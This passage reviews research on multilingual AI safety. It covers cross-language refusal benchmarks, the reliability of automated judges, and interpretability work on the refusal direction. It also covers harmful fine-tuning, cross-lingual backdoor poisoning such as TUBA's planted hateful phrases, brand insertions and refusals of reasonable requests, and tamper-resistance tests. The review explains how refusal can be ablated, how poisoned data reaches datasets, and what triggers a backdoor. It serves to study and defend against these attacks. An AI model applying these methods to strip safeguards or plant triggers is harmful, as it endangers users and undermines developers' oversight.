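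In *ROK-FORTRESS*, Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026) at Scale AI and the Korea AI Safety Institute separated language from setting more directly. They wrote or adapted 1,235 tasks about serious dangers such as terrorism, weapons and fraud. They made four versions of 670 tasks, combining each language (English or Korean) with each setting (the United States or South Korea). To change the setting, Korean speakers replaced American agencies, places and people with Korean equivalents but kept the harmful aim the same. The other 565 tasks mentioned nothing local, so they needed only an English and a Korean version.

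Each task had its own list of up to seven harmful details, with more dangerous details given more weight. Scores ranged from 0 for a refusal to 100 for an answer that supplied every detail. Across 14 models, changing the language to Korean lowered the score by about 10 points on average, and changing the setting to Korea lowered it by about 4. On tasks with no local content, 12 of the 14 models scored lower in Korean.

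Models may have seemed safer in Korean because some of the tricks in the prompts did not survive translation. Expert red-teamers had refined many of the prompts against American models in English, using role-play, emotional appeals and other tricks. Lee and colleagues reduced the prompts to plain requests of one or two sentences and measured how often the models complied. The average difference between the languages shrank to less than one point, because opposite differences in two groups of models largely cancelled out. Proprietary models such as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 still complied less often in Korean, by 4.5 points, while five open models, including DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4, complied more often, by 6.0 points.

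Those open models therefore appeared safer in Korean because of how the attacks had been written. A benchmark made only of elaborate English jailbreaks would have missed their weakness in Korean. The proprietary models' caution seems more genuine, but some models also refused the harmless versions of the tasks up to about twice as often in Korean as in English.

The effect of the setting is harder to interpret. In English, all 14 models scored lower when the task was set in Korea. They may have been more cautious, or they may have had fewer harmful details to give because they know less about Korean facilities and institutions. The score counts specific details, so it can't distinguish between these explanations.

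Akinode and colleagues found the opposite effect for local context, with models refusing culturally adapted African requests least often. Differences in how the two teams prepared their requests could explain this. Lee's team changed names and places but kept each request's aim, whereas many of the African requests were new. Akinode's team had also removed requests that GPT-5.2 refused too easily, which would lower refusal rates regardless of culture.

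### Judges outside English

Local context also affects how graders judge answers. In a trial led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, Canadian annotators assessed answers in Cantonese and found that some supposedly harmful requests were harmless under Canadian law. One concerned T.S. Eliot's poem *The Waste Land*, which is out of copyright in Canada.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the full exercise. Government institutes from several countries and the European Union translated over 6,000 prompts from English into nine languages. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent crime, non-violent crime and jailbreaking. Singapore ran them on two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 27B. A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and human annotators from the institutes checked its judgments.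 The tests are fairly old, since the International Network of AI Safety Institutes published a first account, *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*, in February 2025.

Human annotators judged an average of 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's acceptable. The models scored slightly lower in most other languages than in English, but never more than about 10 to 15% lower. Privacy was an exception, with English scoring up to 14 points below the best other language. Jailbreaking was the weakest category. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one of the models gave acceptable answers to only about half of the jailbreaking prompts.

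The judge disagreed with the human annotators on 18.9% of answers in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu. The rates were 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean, and no more than 5% in the other four languages. In Japanese, the judge's error was larger than the gap between languages that the exercise was meant to measure. Low-resource languages were not always harder to judge, since Kiswahili was among the four with the least disagreement. The rates aren't fully comparable, because some languages were tested on only some of the prompts. Cantonese, for example, had no jailbreaking prompts, which caused the most disagreement in every non-English language where they were used.

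The judge and the annotators disagreed most often over answers that began with a warning and then gave harmful information. The judge tended to rate these as safe, so an automated score would make the models look safer than they were. The annotators weren't perfectly reliable either, since most languages had only a few, and they sometimes changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again. The published results also come from a single run in each language, although repeat runs in English and Japanese gave consistent results.

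*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) criticises how the institutes divided the work. Kenya's team annotated the Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis of them, but did not choose the models or define the measures. The institutes discussed the categories of harm together, but Singapore built the tools that applied them.

Zhang and colleagues checked their judge, GPT-5.2, less thoroughly, using 30 answers in each language. It agreed well with the human evaluators overall, with an average kappa of 0.96 in English, 0.91 in the six languages where the evaluators relied on Google Translate, and 0.75 in the three where native speakers took part. With so few answers, the lower agreement in those three languages could be chance, but native speakers may also notice details that are lost in translation. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced GPT-5.2 as the judge, the unsafe rate for GPT-4o mini's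 answers rose from 6.6% to 9.7%.

A judge that does well on English tests may not be the best choice for translated or adapted ones. Lee and colleagues compared 2,024 panels of three model judges with human labels, using F1, a score that penalises both missed harms and false alarms and is 1 when there are none. The panel that did best on the original English tasks scored 0.88 there, but only 0.75 on the Korean-language version with a Korean setting. They chose a panel that scored between 0.78 and 0.86 on all four versions. All three of its judges were also among the models being tested, though majority voting limits how far any of them could favour itself. Some judges also refused to grade some items. Claude Opus 4.5 was the most accurate single judge, but it graded only 77% of the items.

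Akinode and colleagues had three native speakers label each of 1,500 answers and found that GPT-4.1 agreed with them less in lower-resource languages and less widely supported scripts. Unusual wording can cause automated judges to make errors even in a high-resource language. *Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven automated judges on answers to requests originally written in Chinese, many of which were disguised. Across the 37,660 answers, no judge had both the highest detection rate and the fewest false alarms, and two kinds of disguise made all seven miss more of the unsafe answers. The reference labels came mainly from agreement among other models, and experts checked only samples, so mistakes the models shared could have gone unnoticed.

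## What happens inside the model

Testing a model's answers can show that it refuses less often in another language, but not why. Researchers with access to the model's weights can look for the reason in the numbers it computes while processing a request. They investigate whether the model detected that the request was harmful, and whether it refuses by the same mechanism in every language.

### The refusal direction

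A model processes text in a series of layers. In each layer, it represents every token as a long list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer adjusts. Qwen2.5 7B, for example, has 28 layers and uses 3,584 numbers per token. The activations of the prompt's last token reflect the whole request, and the model uses them to choose how its answer begins. These 3,584 numbers mark a point in a space with 3,584 dimensions, just as two numbers mark a point on a map.

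To find the refusal direction, researchers record the activations for many requests that the model refuses and many that it answers. They average each group and subtract:

r = average activations of refused requests − average activations of answered requests

They can then project any new request onto this direction, which gives it a single score:

score = (activations · r) ÷ length of r

The dot means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding the results. The higher the score, the more the request resembles those the model refuses.

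In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) showed that removing this direction from the activations in every layer made chat models largely unable to refuse harmful requests, while adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

They calculated the direction by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones, rather than refused requests with answered ones. In English the two methods give similar results, because chat models refuse nearly all openly harmful requests. In a language where a model answers most harmful requests, the difference between harmful and harmless requests may have little to do with refusing.

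### Refusal as a threshold

In the simplest account, a model refuses a request if the request's score is above a threshold. As an invented example, suppose each request has only two activations and the threshold is 4. In English, refused requests average (5, 4) and answered requests average (1, 1). The refusal direction is the difference, (4, 3), which has a length of 5. A request at (5, 4) scores (5 × 4 + 4 × 3) ÷ 5 = 6.4, so the model refuses it.

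| Request | Activations | Score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| English, harmful | (5, 4) | 6.4 | Refused |
| English, harmless | (1, 1) | 1.4 | Answered |
| Language A, harmful | (0, 4) | 2.4 | Answered |
| Language A, harmless | (2, 0) | 1.6 | Answered |
| Language B, harmful | (2, 0.5) | 1.9 | Answered |
| Language B, harmless | (2, 0) | 1.6 | Answered |

In language A, the model's representations of the harmful and harmless requests are about 4.5 apart, almost as far as in English (5), and the second number alone is enough to distinguish them. But most of that distance is at right angles to the refusal direction. Along that direction, the harmful request scores only 0.8 higher than the harmless one, compared with 5 higher in English, so it stays below the threshold and the model answers it.

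In language B, the two requests are only 0.5 apart, so the model barely distinguishes the harmful one from the other. In both languages, a user would see the model answer a harmful request.

Ahnouch and Elaachak (2026), in *Semantic Fibers and Cross-Gram Interference*, use a similar threshold and define a multilingual jailbreak as a request that scores above it in English but not in translation. They add a case between A and B, in which another direction separates harmful from harmless requests but would amplify random noise too much to be reliable. They tested mostly on synthetic data. The one real multilingual model they examined fell into this middle case, so a failure like language A's may be hard to repair even though the model contains the information needed to distinguish harmful requests.

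### Is the harm recognised?

*Minionese* looked for both failures in its three small models, using its translated harmful requests and their harmless counterparts. For each language and layer, the researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts from the activations whether a request is harmful. They also calculated a silhouette score, which compares each request's distance from its own group (harmful or harmless) with its distance from the other group. A score of 1 means the groups are tight and far apart, and 0 means they overlap.

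Finally, they measured the angle between the activation pattern that marks harm in English and the one that marks it in each of the other languages. An angle of 0° means the patterns match, and 90° means they have nothing in common.

| Resource tier | Separation of harmful and harmless requests | Probe's AUC (0.5 is guessing) | Angle to English |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (highest) | High | At least 0.85 | 40–65° |
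| 2 | High | At least 0.85 | Larger than in tier 1 |
| 3 | Lower | At least 0.85 | Larger again |
| 4 (lowest) | Lowest, with one language near or below zero | Lower, near 0.5 in late layers for two languages | About 85–90° |

The researchers conclude that tier 3 mostly fails the same way language A does. A probe can still detect the harm, but the models answer many of the requests. In tier 4 the harm signal breaks down, as in language B.

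Their own classification is less clear-cut. They labelled each combination of language and layer as a failure to recognise harm, a failure to act on it, or a mixture of both. Most were mixtures, and a few in tier 4 were failures of recognition. They found no case in which a strong harm signal failed to trigger a refusal, so recognition and refusal seem to weaken together.

The probe results may also overstate how much harm the models detect. The probes did well from the early layers onward, before a model has done much processing. Each harmless twin differs from its harmful request in a few words, so a probe could succeed by picking out words that recur in the harmful versions, even if the model does not represent what those words imply.

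*Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (2026) trained probes on English prompts and tested them in other languages, using Qwen2.5 7B and Aya Expanse 8B. When the harmless prompts were hard to tell from the harmful ones, the probes performed worse in languages with lower resource tiers. Easier comparisons had hidden this decline.

The large angles also need caution, because two probes could point in different directions even if the model represents harm the same way in both languages. *Minionese* has 770 plain translations per language, but each model uses thousands of numbers per token. With so few examples, many directions separate the two groups about equally well, and a probe may pick any of them.

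Two other details fit the threshold account poorly. The researchers set the threshold at 0.95 for every model and layer without showing that models start to refuse there. Also, if a stronger harm signal triggers refusal, languages with a stronger harm signal should also have a stronger refusal signal, but the correlation between the two was positive only in Qwen (0.53) and negative in Aya (−0.79) and Llama (−0.68).

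### One direction for many languages

A model could refuse by the same mechanism in every language even if it recognises harm less well in some. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*. They translated harmful and harmless English requests into 13 languages to make the PolyRefuse dataset. Before calculating a refusal direction in each language, they dropped the harmful requests that the model was not inclined to refuse. They then removed the direction from the model and sent the model 572 harmful requests per language.

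Removing the English direction made every model tested answer far more harmful requests in the other languages. Directions calculated in German, Chinese and Thai worked almost as well. With any one of them removed, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B answered around 90% or more of the harmful requests in all the languages where they normally refused. Adding a direction had the opposite effect. With the English direction added, Gemma answered no harmful requests in most languages.

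The exception was one low-resource language, in which the three models answered 57% to 83% of harmful requests before any change. Adding the English direction to Gemma lowered its rate from 58% to 28%. Wang and colleagues therefore limit their claim to "safety-aligned" languages, those in which a model already refuses reliably.

If the direction is shared, something else must explain why the models refuse less often outside English. One proposed explanation is that they separate harmful from harmless requests less clearly in other languages. The table gives the silhouette scores, which measure this separation, with the share of harmful requests each model answered in parentheses.

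| Model | English | German, Thai and Chinese | The low-resource exception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.50 (1.9%) | 0.22–0.24 (3.5–11.9%) | 0.32 (82.9%) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.39 (9.6%) | 0.20–0.24 (13.5–21.0%) | 0.29 (74.0%) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.31 (0.4%) | 0.28–0.29 (1.4–4.5%) | 0.23 (56.6%) |

English has the highest silhouette score on every model, as the explanation predicts. But on Llama and Qwen, the language with by far the most harmful answers scores higher than German, in which the models usually refuse. Wang and colleagues suggest that the harmful requests in that language are close together, which raises the score even though they are not far from the harmless ones. If so, the silhouette score is a poor measure of the distance between harmful and harmless requests, which is the property that matters.

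Individual requests provide better evidence. Inside the model, harmful requests that it answered lay between the harmless ones and the harmful ones it refused. Wang and colleagues shifted refused harmful requests toward the answered ones by the average difference between the two groups, and the model then answered 20% to 70% of them. Shifting answered requests by the same amount in the opposite direction made the model refuse nearly all of them. A request's position therefore affects whether the model refuses, as the threshold account predicts.

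*Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) also points to a shared mechanism. It identified internal pathways that a model uses when it refuses in both high-resource and other languages. Disabling them damaged safety much more than disabling random pathways of the same size.

A single direction is still a simplified account of refusal (*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, 2026). *Minionese* searched for up to five refusal directions per model and found that only the main one carried over from English to other languages. Along that direction, the average gap between harmful and harmless requests outside English was 55% of the English gap on Qwen, 62% on Aya and 27% on Llama, but it was close to zero in tier 4. The search favoured directions that worked in many languages, so some of this carry-over results from how the directions were chosen.

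### The English signal in four African languages

In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) dispute that models have a universal representation of harm. They built a dataset, LoDNA, from Do-Not-Answer, an English collection of requests that a model should refuse. Native speakers corrected machine translations of the requests into Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, then wrote a second version of each request that sounded more natural locally and kept its harmful intent.

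For each language, the researchers subtracted the average activations of safe prompts from those of harmful ones. They then calculated how much of the English difference appeared in the result:

retained share = (English difference · other language's difference) ÷ (English difference · English difference)

In the invented example, the harmful request scores 0.8 higher than the harmless one in language A and 5 higher in English, so language A retains 16% of the English signal. The table gives the real figures, with the literal translation first and the localised version second.

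| Model | Twi | Hausa | Amharic | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 3.7% / 2.4% | −0.6% / −2.9% | 2.1% / 1.9% | −7.4% / −7.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.8% / 4.9% | −1.6% / −3.7% | −7.4% / −7.6% | 27.3% / 27.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 8.6% / 6.6% | 1.0% / −2.2% | −1.2% / 0.5% | −1.1% / −2.3% |

In 11 of the 12 pairings, the models retained less than 10% of the English signal. A negative number means that harmful prompts resembled refused English requests slightly less than safe prompts did.

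Some of this loss could come from the choice of safe prompts. Oppong and colleagues took them from different sources in different languages, such as a dataset about prompt safety for English and a collection of parallel sentences for translation for Twi. Subtracting them from the harmful prompts therefore captures differences in subject and style as well as in harm, and the differences in subject and style vary by language. The model could represent harm identically in two languages and the retained share could still be low.

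Results can depend heavily on the method. In Swahili on Llama 3.1 8B, Oppong and colleagues found their strongest English signal, while *Minionese*, which compared harmful prompts with matched harmless ones, found almost none.

The literal and localised versions produced nearly the same difference from safe prompts, with a cosine similarity of 0.95 to 0.996 (1 means identical directions). Oppong and colleagues take this as a sign that the models grasp the shared meaning but don't connect it to refusal. However, they subtracted the same safe prompts from both versions, which makes the results more alike. Some localised versions also differed only slightly from the literal ones. One published Swahili example only replaces one word for "fake" with another. The high similarity is therefore weak evidence that the models understood the requests.

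Their example of a model that understands a harmful request but doesn't refuse it has a similar problem. The text describes Mistral's Swahili answer as coherent and compliant, but according to the note beside the example, the model only partly understood the request.

To connect the activations with behaviour, they calculated how likely the models were to begin an answer with one of a set of standard refusal phrases. The average probability was about 1%, but the true refusal rate may be higher because a model can refuse in other words. The probability also didn't match how much of the English signal the models retained in each language. It was 3.6% in Hausa, where they retained almost none, and about 0.2% in the other three languages.

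### Which claims conflict

Wang and colleagues changed the refusal direction and found that it controls refusal in many languages. Oppong and colleagues observed the models without changing them and found that harmful requests in four languages barely activate this direction. Both results would follow if the models have one refusal mechanism that requests in low-resource languages rarely trigger, so they don't necessarily contradict each other.

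The papers also share no language except English. Oppong and colleagues acknowledge that models of this size have had no explicit safety training in African languages, so none of the four they study is clearly "safety-aligned" in Wang and colleagues' sense.

The papers conflict on whether a language's resources matter. Wang and colleagues write that the shared direction does not seem to depend on resources, and they found roughly parallel refusal directions even in the low-resource exception. Oppong and colleagues, however, found directions that mostly had little in common with the English one.

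Wang and colleagues translated the same collections of harmful and harmless prompts into every language, so any difference in subject or style between the collections recurs in every language and makes the directions look more alike. Oppong and colleagues used different safe prompts in each language, which makes the directions look less alike.

*Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) provides the most direct test. Ivanova repeated Wang and colleagues' procedure on Qwen2.5 14B, adding Belarusian and two languages with fewer digital resources, here called X and Y. The table shows the share of harmful requests the model answered after she removed each language's direction.

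| Direction removed | English | Belarusian | Language X | Language Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.9% | 24.7% | 87.9% | 92.0% |
| English | 99.8% | 99.8% | 97.7% | 99.1% |
| Belarusian | 93.2% | 95.5% | 89.5% | 96.5% |
| Language X | 5.9% | 43.9% | 72.2% | 84.6% |
| Language Y | 33.2% | 71.9% | 88.6% | 92.0% |

Removing the English direction eliminated most of the few remaining refusals in X and Y. Adding it lowered the share of harmful requests the model answered from 88% to 41% in X and from 92% to 43% in Y. The English mechanism therefore works in these languages, although harmful requests seldom activate it. This supports the reading in which the two papers are compatible, but it doesn't show that the model recognises the harm, because adding the direction can also make a model refuse harmless requests.

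The reverse transfer was much weaker. Removing X's direction had almost no effect on refusals in English. But removing Y's direction raised the share of harmful requests answered in Belarusian from 24.7% to 71.9%, or 63% of the largest possible increase. Ivanova's conclusion that directions from poorly protected languages don't reliably change refusal in any language is therefore too strong for Y.

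X's and Y's directions may be weak partly because of how researchers calculate them. A model that answers about 90% of harmful requests provides few refusals to average, so the average may be too noisy to use even if an underlying direction exists.

Resources alone don't explain the pattern either. Ivanova describes Belarusian as low-resource too, but its refusal direction was close to the English one. X's direction was almost at right angles to the English one in the layer she used. It aligned better in later layers, while Y's aligned better in earlier ones. Oppong and colleagues took their main figures from layer 16 in every model, so they could have missed a stronger signal in other layers.

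Belarusian also had the second-best separation of harmful and harmless requests, with a silhouette score of 0.17. English scored 0.36, and X and Y scored about 0.05 and 0.07. Roughly, this model refuses more often in languages with better separation, as Wang and colleagues had proposed.

### Differences between models

The degree of sharing also depends on the model. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (Upadhyaya and Sikdar, 2026) studied Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B in eight languages. It used sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. The study looked for features that predicted whether the answer would be harmful, and for others that identified the prompt's language.

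In Llama and Qwen, the safety and language features pointed in similar directions, especially in the late layers, where the safety signals were strongest. In Gemma they were largely separate. Where they overlapped, changing the safety features could also affect the language of the answer, in one case switching it completely. The shared direction still worked on all three models, but intervening on safety can have side effects in some models and not in others.

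All of these experiments used open models, mostly released in 2024 and with 7 to 14 billion parameters. Wang and colleagues and Ivanova tested cause and effect by changing the models' activations. *Minionese* and Oppong and colleagues rely on correlations, as both acknowledge, and compare other languages with a direction calculated from English. If a model represented harm differently in another language, that comparison would suggest a failure even if the model refused reliably in that language.

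Larger commercial models offer only indirect evidence, through their answers. Zhang and colleagues found that one underlying factor accounted for most of the differences in safety across their 61 configurations. It was about seven times as strong as the next factor on MultiJail and three times as strong on XSafety. They infer that models refuse different kinds of harm through a shared mechanism. But the factor reflects differences between models, so the same pattern would appear if each company trained several separate mechanisms to a similar standard.

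The small-model experiments also don't explain why the Grok and DeepSeek models that Zhang and colleagues tested were least safe in English, where harmful requests should activate the refusal direction best. DeepSeek releases its models' weights, so researchers could look for the reason in the activations, but none of these experiments included a DeepSeek model.

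## Harmful fine-tuning and poisoned data in one language

If a model refuses through much the same mechanism in many languages, training that damages the mechanism in one language should damage it in the others too. In a fine-tuning attack, the attacker deliberately causes this damage by training a finished model on harmful requests paired with answers that comply, until the model largely stops refusing. An attacker who can only slip examples into a developer's dataset is more likely to plant a backdoor, because the developer would probably notice if the model stopped refusing altogether.

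### A hundred examples

In *Towards Understanding the Fragility of Multilingual LLMs against Fine-Tuning Attacks*, Poppi, Yong and colleagues (2024; cited by Dan and colleagues as 2025, its publication date) fine-tuned two open models, Qwen-2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 100 harmful examples in a single language. They repeated the attack with machine translations of the examples and tested the resulting models in nine languages. They counted an answer as harmful only if two automatic judges both labelled it harmful, which reduces false alarms but misses more harmful answers.

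The models became much more harmful in the other languages too, whichever language the examples were in. With English examples, Qwen-2's rate of harmful answers rose from 0% to 50.8% in English, and its average rate across four other languages rose from 4.6% to 45.3%.

The models mostly kept their general ability. On a multilingual general-knowledge exam, Llama's scores changed by about a point in most languages. Qwen-2 improved slightly in English, but its Bengali score fell from 50.5 to about 42, whether the harmful examples were in English, Italian or Chinese. Poppi and colleagues describe the attack as leaving multilingual ability unharmed, which overlooks this drop.

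### Which weights matter

To find out why the damage spreads, Poppi and colleagues estimated how much each weight contributed to it:

importance = |change in the weight × gradient of the loss|

The loss measures how improbable a set of harmful answers is under the original model. The gradient is how steeply that loss rises or falls as the weight changes. Multiplying the two gives a rough estimate of how far the attack's change to that one weight shifted the loss. Here are two weights with invented values:

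| Weight | Change during the attack | Gradient | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| B | 0.01 | 5 | 0.05 |

Weight A changed ten times as much as weight B, but B matters more because the loss is much more sensitive to it. Ranking weights by size of change would put A first. Poppi and colleagues also tried that ranking, and it took more weights to reproduce the attack. Their own measure is still crude because it scores each weight separately and drops the sign, so a change that made harmful answers less likely scores as high as one that made them more likely.

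They checked the ranking by copying the attacked model's values for the weights ranked most important into the original model. Copying the top 20% made the model about as harmful in English as the full attack did, so the changes to the other 80% were mostly unnecessary. But 20% of an 8-billion-weight model is 1.6 billion weights, which is not a small set that a developer could locate and guard.

They then ranked the weights again using harmful answers in other languages. For the Qwen-2 model attacked in English, the top fifth of weights for English shared between 61.5% and 90.5% of its weights with the top fifth for each of four other languages. It shared 36.2% with the top fifth for harmless answers, compared with the 20% expected by chance. On Llama, the overlap between languages was 98.9%, but the overlap with harmless answers was also high, at 49.5%. Many of these weights evidently do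 more than control refusals.

The harmful answers in different languages were translations of the same dialogues, so some of the overlap may come from their shared subject matter. The paper does not compare translations of harmless dialogues with each other, which would have shown how much. The copying test is better evidence, because copying in the weights that mattered for harmful answers in both of two languages made the model harmful, while copying in those that mattered for harmless answers left it safe.

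The weights that ranked highly in all five languages produced about half of the attack's increase in harmful answers. Copying just these weights into Qwen-2 raised the average rate of harmful answers from 3.7% to 25.6%, while the full attack raised it to 46.4%.

### Freezing weights and adapting models

Earlier researchers had found that freezing the important weights, so that later training can't change them, doesn't stop fine-tuning attacks. They had suggested that training reaches the same behaviour by another route. Poppi and colleagues tested this explanation by freezing the shared weights, repeating the attack and ranking the weights again.

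The new set of important weights had no overlap with the frozen set, but this follows automatically from the measure, since a frozen weight has a change of zero and so an importance of zero. It is therefore not evidence for the other route, although the paper presents it as such. Copying the new set into the original Qwen-2 does support the explanation, because it raised the average rate to 23.6%, nearly as high as the first set had. The model evidently has more than one way to become harmful, and blocking one leaves others open. Even if freezing worked, it would only help a company that runs the training itself, because anyone who holds the weights can unfreeze them.

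The damage also carries over to models that other developers have adapted. Poppi and colleagues took a version of Llama 3.1 that volunteers had trained further on Turkish, which gave harmful answers to only 2.9% of Turkish requests. After they copied in the harmful weight values found on the original Llama, the rate rose to 19.4% in Turkish, and the average across five other languages rose from 2.2% to 19.8%. They had not used Turkish to choose the weights. This is only one adapted model, and Llama 3.1 had probably learned some Turkish during pretraining, so the result may not hold for a language that is new to a model.

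### Shared weights without a shared trigger

Poppi and colleagues conclude that the information a model uses to refuse requests does not depend on language. Yet the tests with translated requests showed that refusals transfer poorly between languages.

Both can be true, because a model can use one refusal mechanism for all languages but still have to recognise harm in each language. Harmful fine-tuning in one language can disable the shared mechanism, so that the model complies in every language whether or not it recognises the harm. Even when the mechanism is intact, the model can fail to refuse a request because it doesn't recognise the harm in that language. Ivanova's results for the refusal direction are consistent with this explanation.

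Before the attack, Qwen-2 gave harmful answers no more than 9% of the time in the five languages with published figures, so it already refused harmful requests in all of them. An experiment on such languages can show that refusals in different languages depend on the same weights, but not why a model lacks refusals in other languages.

In *Who Transfers Safety?*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) also looked at languages with weaker refusals. They searched the attention layers of Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B for neurons (here, single rows or columns of weights) that mattered for jailbreak requests but not for ordinary ones. Attacks succeeded more often in languages that shared fewer of these neurons with English. Switching off the shared neurons raised the average success rate outside English from 18.1% to 27.6% on Qwen3 and from 34.3% to 40.7% on Llama, while switching off random neurons had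 almost no effect.

Their figures don't support their description of this damage as comparable to switching off each language's full set of safety neurons. Switching off the full sets raised the average from 15.6% to 41.5% on Qwen3 and from 30.2% to 67.0% on Llama. The comparison is inexact because those averages include English and the full sets contain more neurons, but the shared neurons seem to account for only part of a model's safety in other languages.

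Harmful fine-tuning can damage a model's safety more in one language than in another, even though the languages share the same weights. After fine-tuning on harmful Chinese examples, Qwen-2 was more harmful in English than in Chinese. Poppi and colleagues suggest that the judges may be more sensitive to harm in some languages, or that the Chinese examples may have preserved more of the model's original restraint in Chinese.

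### Backdoors that cross languages

Ordinary testing can easily miss a backdoor because it rarely includes the trigger. In *TUBA*, He, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied whether a backdoor planted in one or two languages works in others. They trained models to follow instructions in twelve languages, with 5,000 examples in each. In the poisoned languages, they added a trigger to a fifth of the instructions and replaced their answers with unwanted behaviour. Poisoning one language this way affects only 1.7% of the dataset. They then gave the trained models instructions in all twelve languages, with the trigger translated to match.

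In the table, success means the trigger produced the planted behaviour. The results are for BLOOM, an open multilingual model with 7.1 billion weights, after the researchers poisoned the data in two languages.

| Planted behaviour | Languages with over 90% success | Average success in the ten unpoisoned languages |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed hateful phrase | 7 of 12 | 53.9% |
| Refusing a reasonable request, in English | 7 of 12 | 69.7% |
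| Refusing a reasonable request, in the user's language | 3 of 12 | 49.0% |
| Inserting a brand name | 7 of 12 | 50.2% |

He et al. claim success rates above 90% in more than seven of the twelve languages. The detailed results for this pair show exactly seven, for three of the four behaviours. Two of those seven are the poisoned languages, so the backdoor was almost fully effective in five languages with no poisoned examples. Transfer was weakest in five other languages that were missing from BLOOM's pretraining data, presumably because the model barely understood the translated trigger.

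The backdoor transferred better in more capable models. The researchers also used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to poison GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o with examples in only one language. Poisoned examples in French or Chinese made GPT-4o refuse in the user's language more than 99% of the time, on average across the twelve languages. The reported 99% success across 26 languages comes from an easier test, in which the instruction and its trigger stayed in the poisoned language and only the answer had to be in another. The trigger therefore never had to transfer between languages.

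None of these backdoors made a model help with a dangerous request. *TUBA* measures how widely planted behaviour spreads, so its rates give little evidence of how easily an attacker could plant a backdoor that bypasses refusals.

The attacker doesn't need to control the training, but does need several other things to go right:

- The poisoned examples must reach a dataset that a developer uses, for example through a shared annotation project or a public download.
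- They must survive any filtering and still make up enough of the data. When the researchers poisoned only 5% of the examples in each of two languages (0.8% of the total), the average success rate was still above 40% for the three behaviours they report, and above 65% for refusals in English.
- Someone must later use the trigger. The attacker can do this personally, or choose a common name or topic so that ordinary users set it off.
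- The model must understand both the poisoned language and the user's.

A customer of a fine-tuning service can easily meet the first condition, but this poisons only the customer's own copy of the model. Other people are at risk only if the customer offers it to them.

Removing the backdoor proved difficult. On BLOOM, further training on clean examples lowered the average success rate of the hateful-phrase attack only from 61.6% to 53.9%, and a filter that deletes out-of-place words lowered it to 51.9%. Comparing the model's output with a clean reference model's output brought it to zero, but a developer who has a trustworthy model may have little need for the suspect one. When the reference model also had a backdoor, the method passed that backdoor on.

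The language of a request can also trigger a backdoor, as *BadLingual* (2025) describes. Such a backdoor would affect only people who write in the chosen language, so a developer testing in English would never see it. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls defence against such triggers an open problem. Safety filters can carry backdoors too. *Char-mander Use mBackdoor!* (2025) reports that poisoning a toxicity classifier's training data in one language changed its judgements in others.

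### Screening by fine-tuning services

*Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) reports that, as of July 2025, OpenAI and Amazon's Bedrock screened the examples customers uploaded for fine-tuning, but Google's Vertex AI did not. Poppi and colleagues argue that such screening has to cover every language.

There seems to be no published test of how well these services screen examples in languages other than English. The closest evidence is about general moderation tools, which a company might use for this screening. *A Comparative Benchmark of a Moroccan Darija Toxicity Detection Model* (2025) notes that OpenAI's moderation model had not been specifically tested on or adapted to Moroccan Arabic, but the paper presents a competing product, so the claim comes from an interested party. He et al. add that existing methods for cleaning training data were mostly developed for high-resource languages and work less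 well in others.

Better language coverage would solve only part of the problem. *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) ran OpenAI's moderation tool over a range of datasets designed to corrupt a model. The tool flagged nothing in most of them, and in one of the others it flagged only harmless examples. *TUBA*'s planted refusals would be similarly hard to detect, because a polite refusal contains nothing offensive.

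Training examples that are each acceptable can have bad effects together. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) describes models that learned appropriate behaviour in one setting and then applied it where it was inappropriate. On questions about gender equality, their rate of bad answers rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1%. A company would have to test both the data and the finished model in several languages.

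### Weights that resist tampering

Because nobody can screen what people do with weights they have downloaded, researchers have tried to build models that still refuse harmful requests after further training. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) attacked 21 open models, including five with built-in defences, in nine ways. They scored each answer to a harmful request from 0 to 1 by how fully, specifically and convincingly it complied. For each attack, they searched for the most damaging version that lowered the model's score on a general-ability test by no more than a tenth.

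For every model, at least one attack pushed the score above 0.74. The multilingual attack, based on Poppi and colleagues' work, averaged 0.76, compared with 0.82 for ordinary harmful fine-tuning of all the weights. Most of the defences made little difference. The defence that reduced the worst score most, by 0.12, also cut the model's general-ability score from about 0.45 to 0.18 before any attack. Some defences worked better against a deliberately weakened attack, and one lowered the score from 0.56 to 0.07, but none was effective against the full-strength attack. Most of the tests used models with at most 8 billion weights, and the two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion, were no harder to corrupt.

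*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) points out that these defences assume an attacker will fine-tune the model, but someone with the weights can also edit the refusal mechanism directly.

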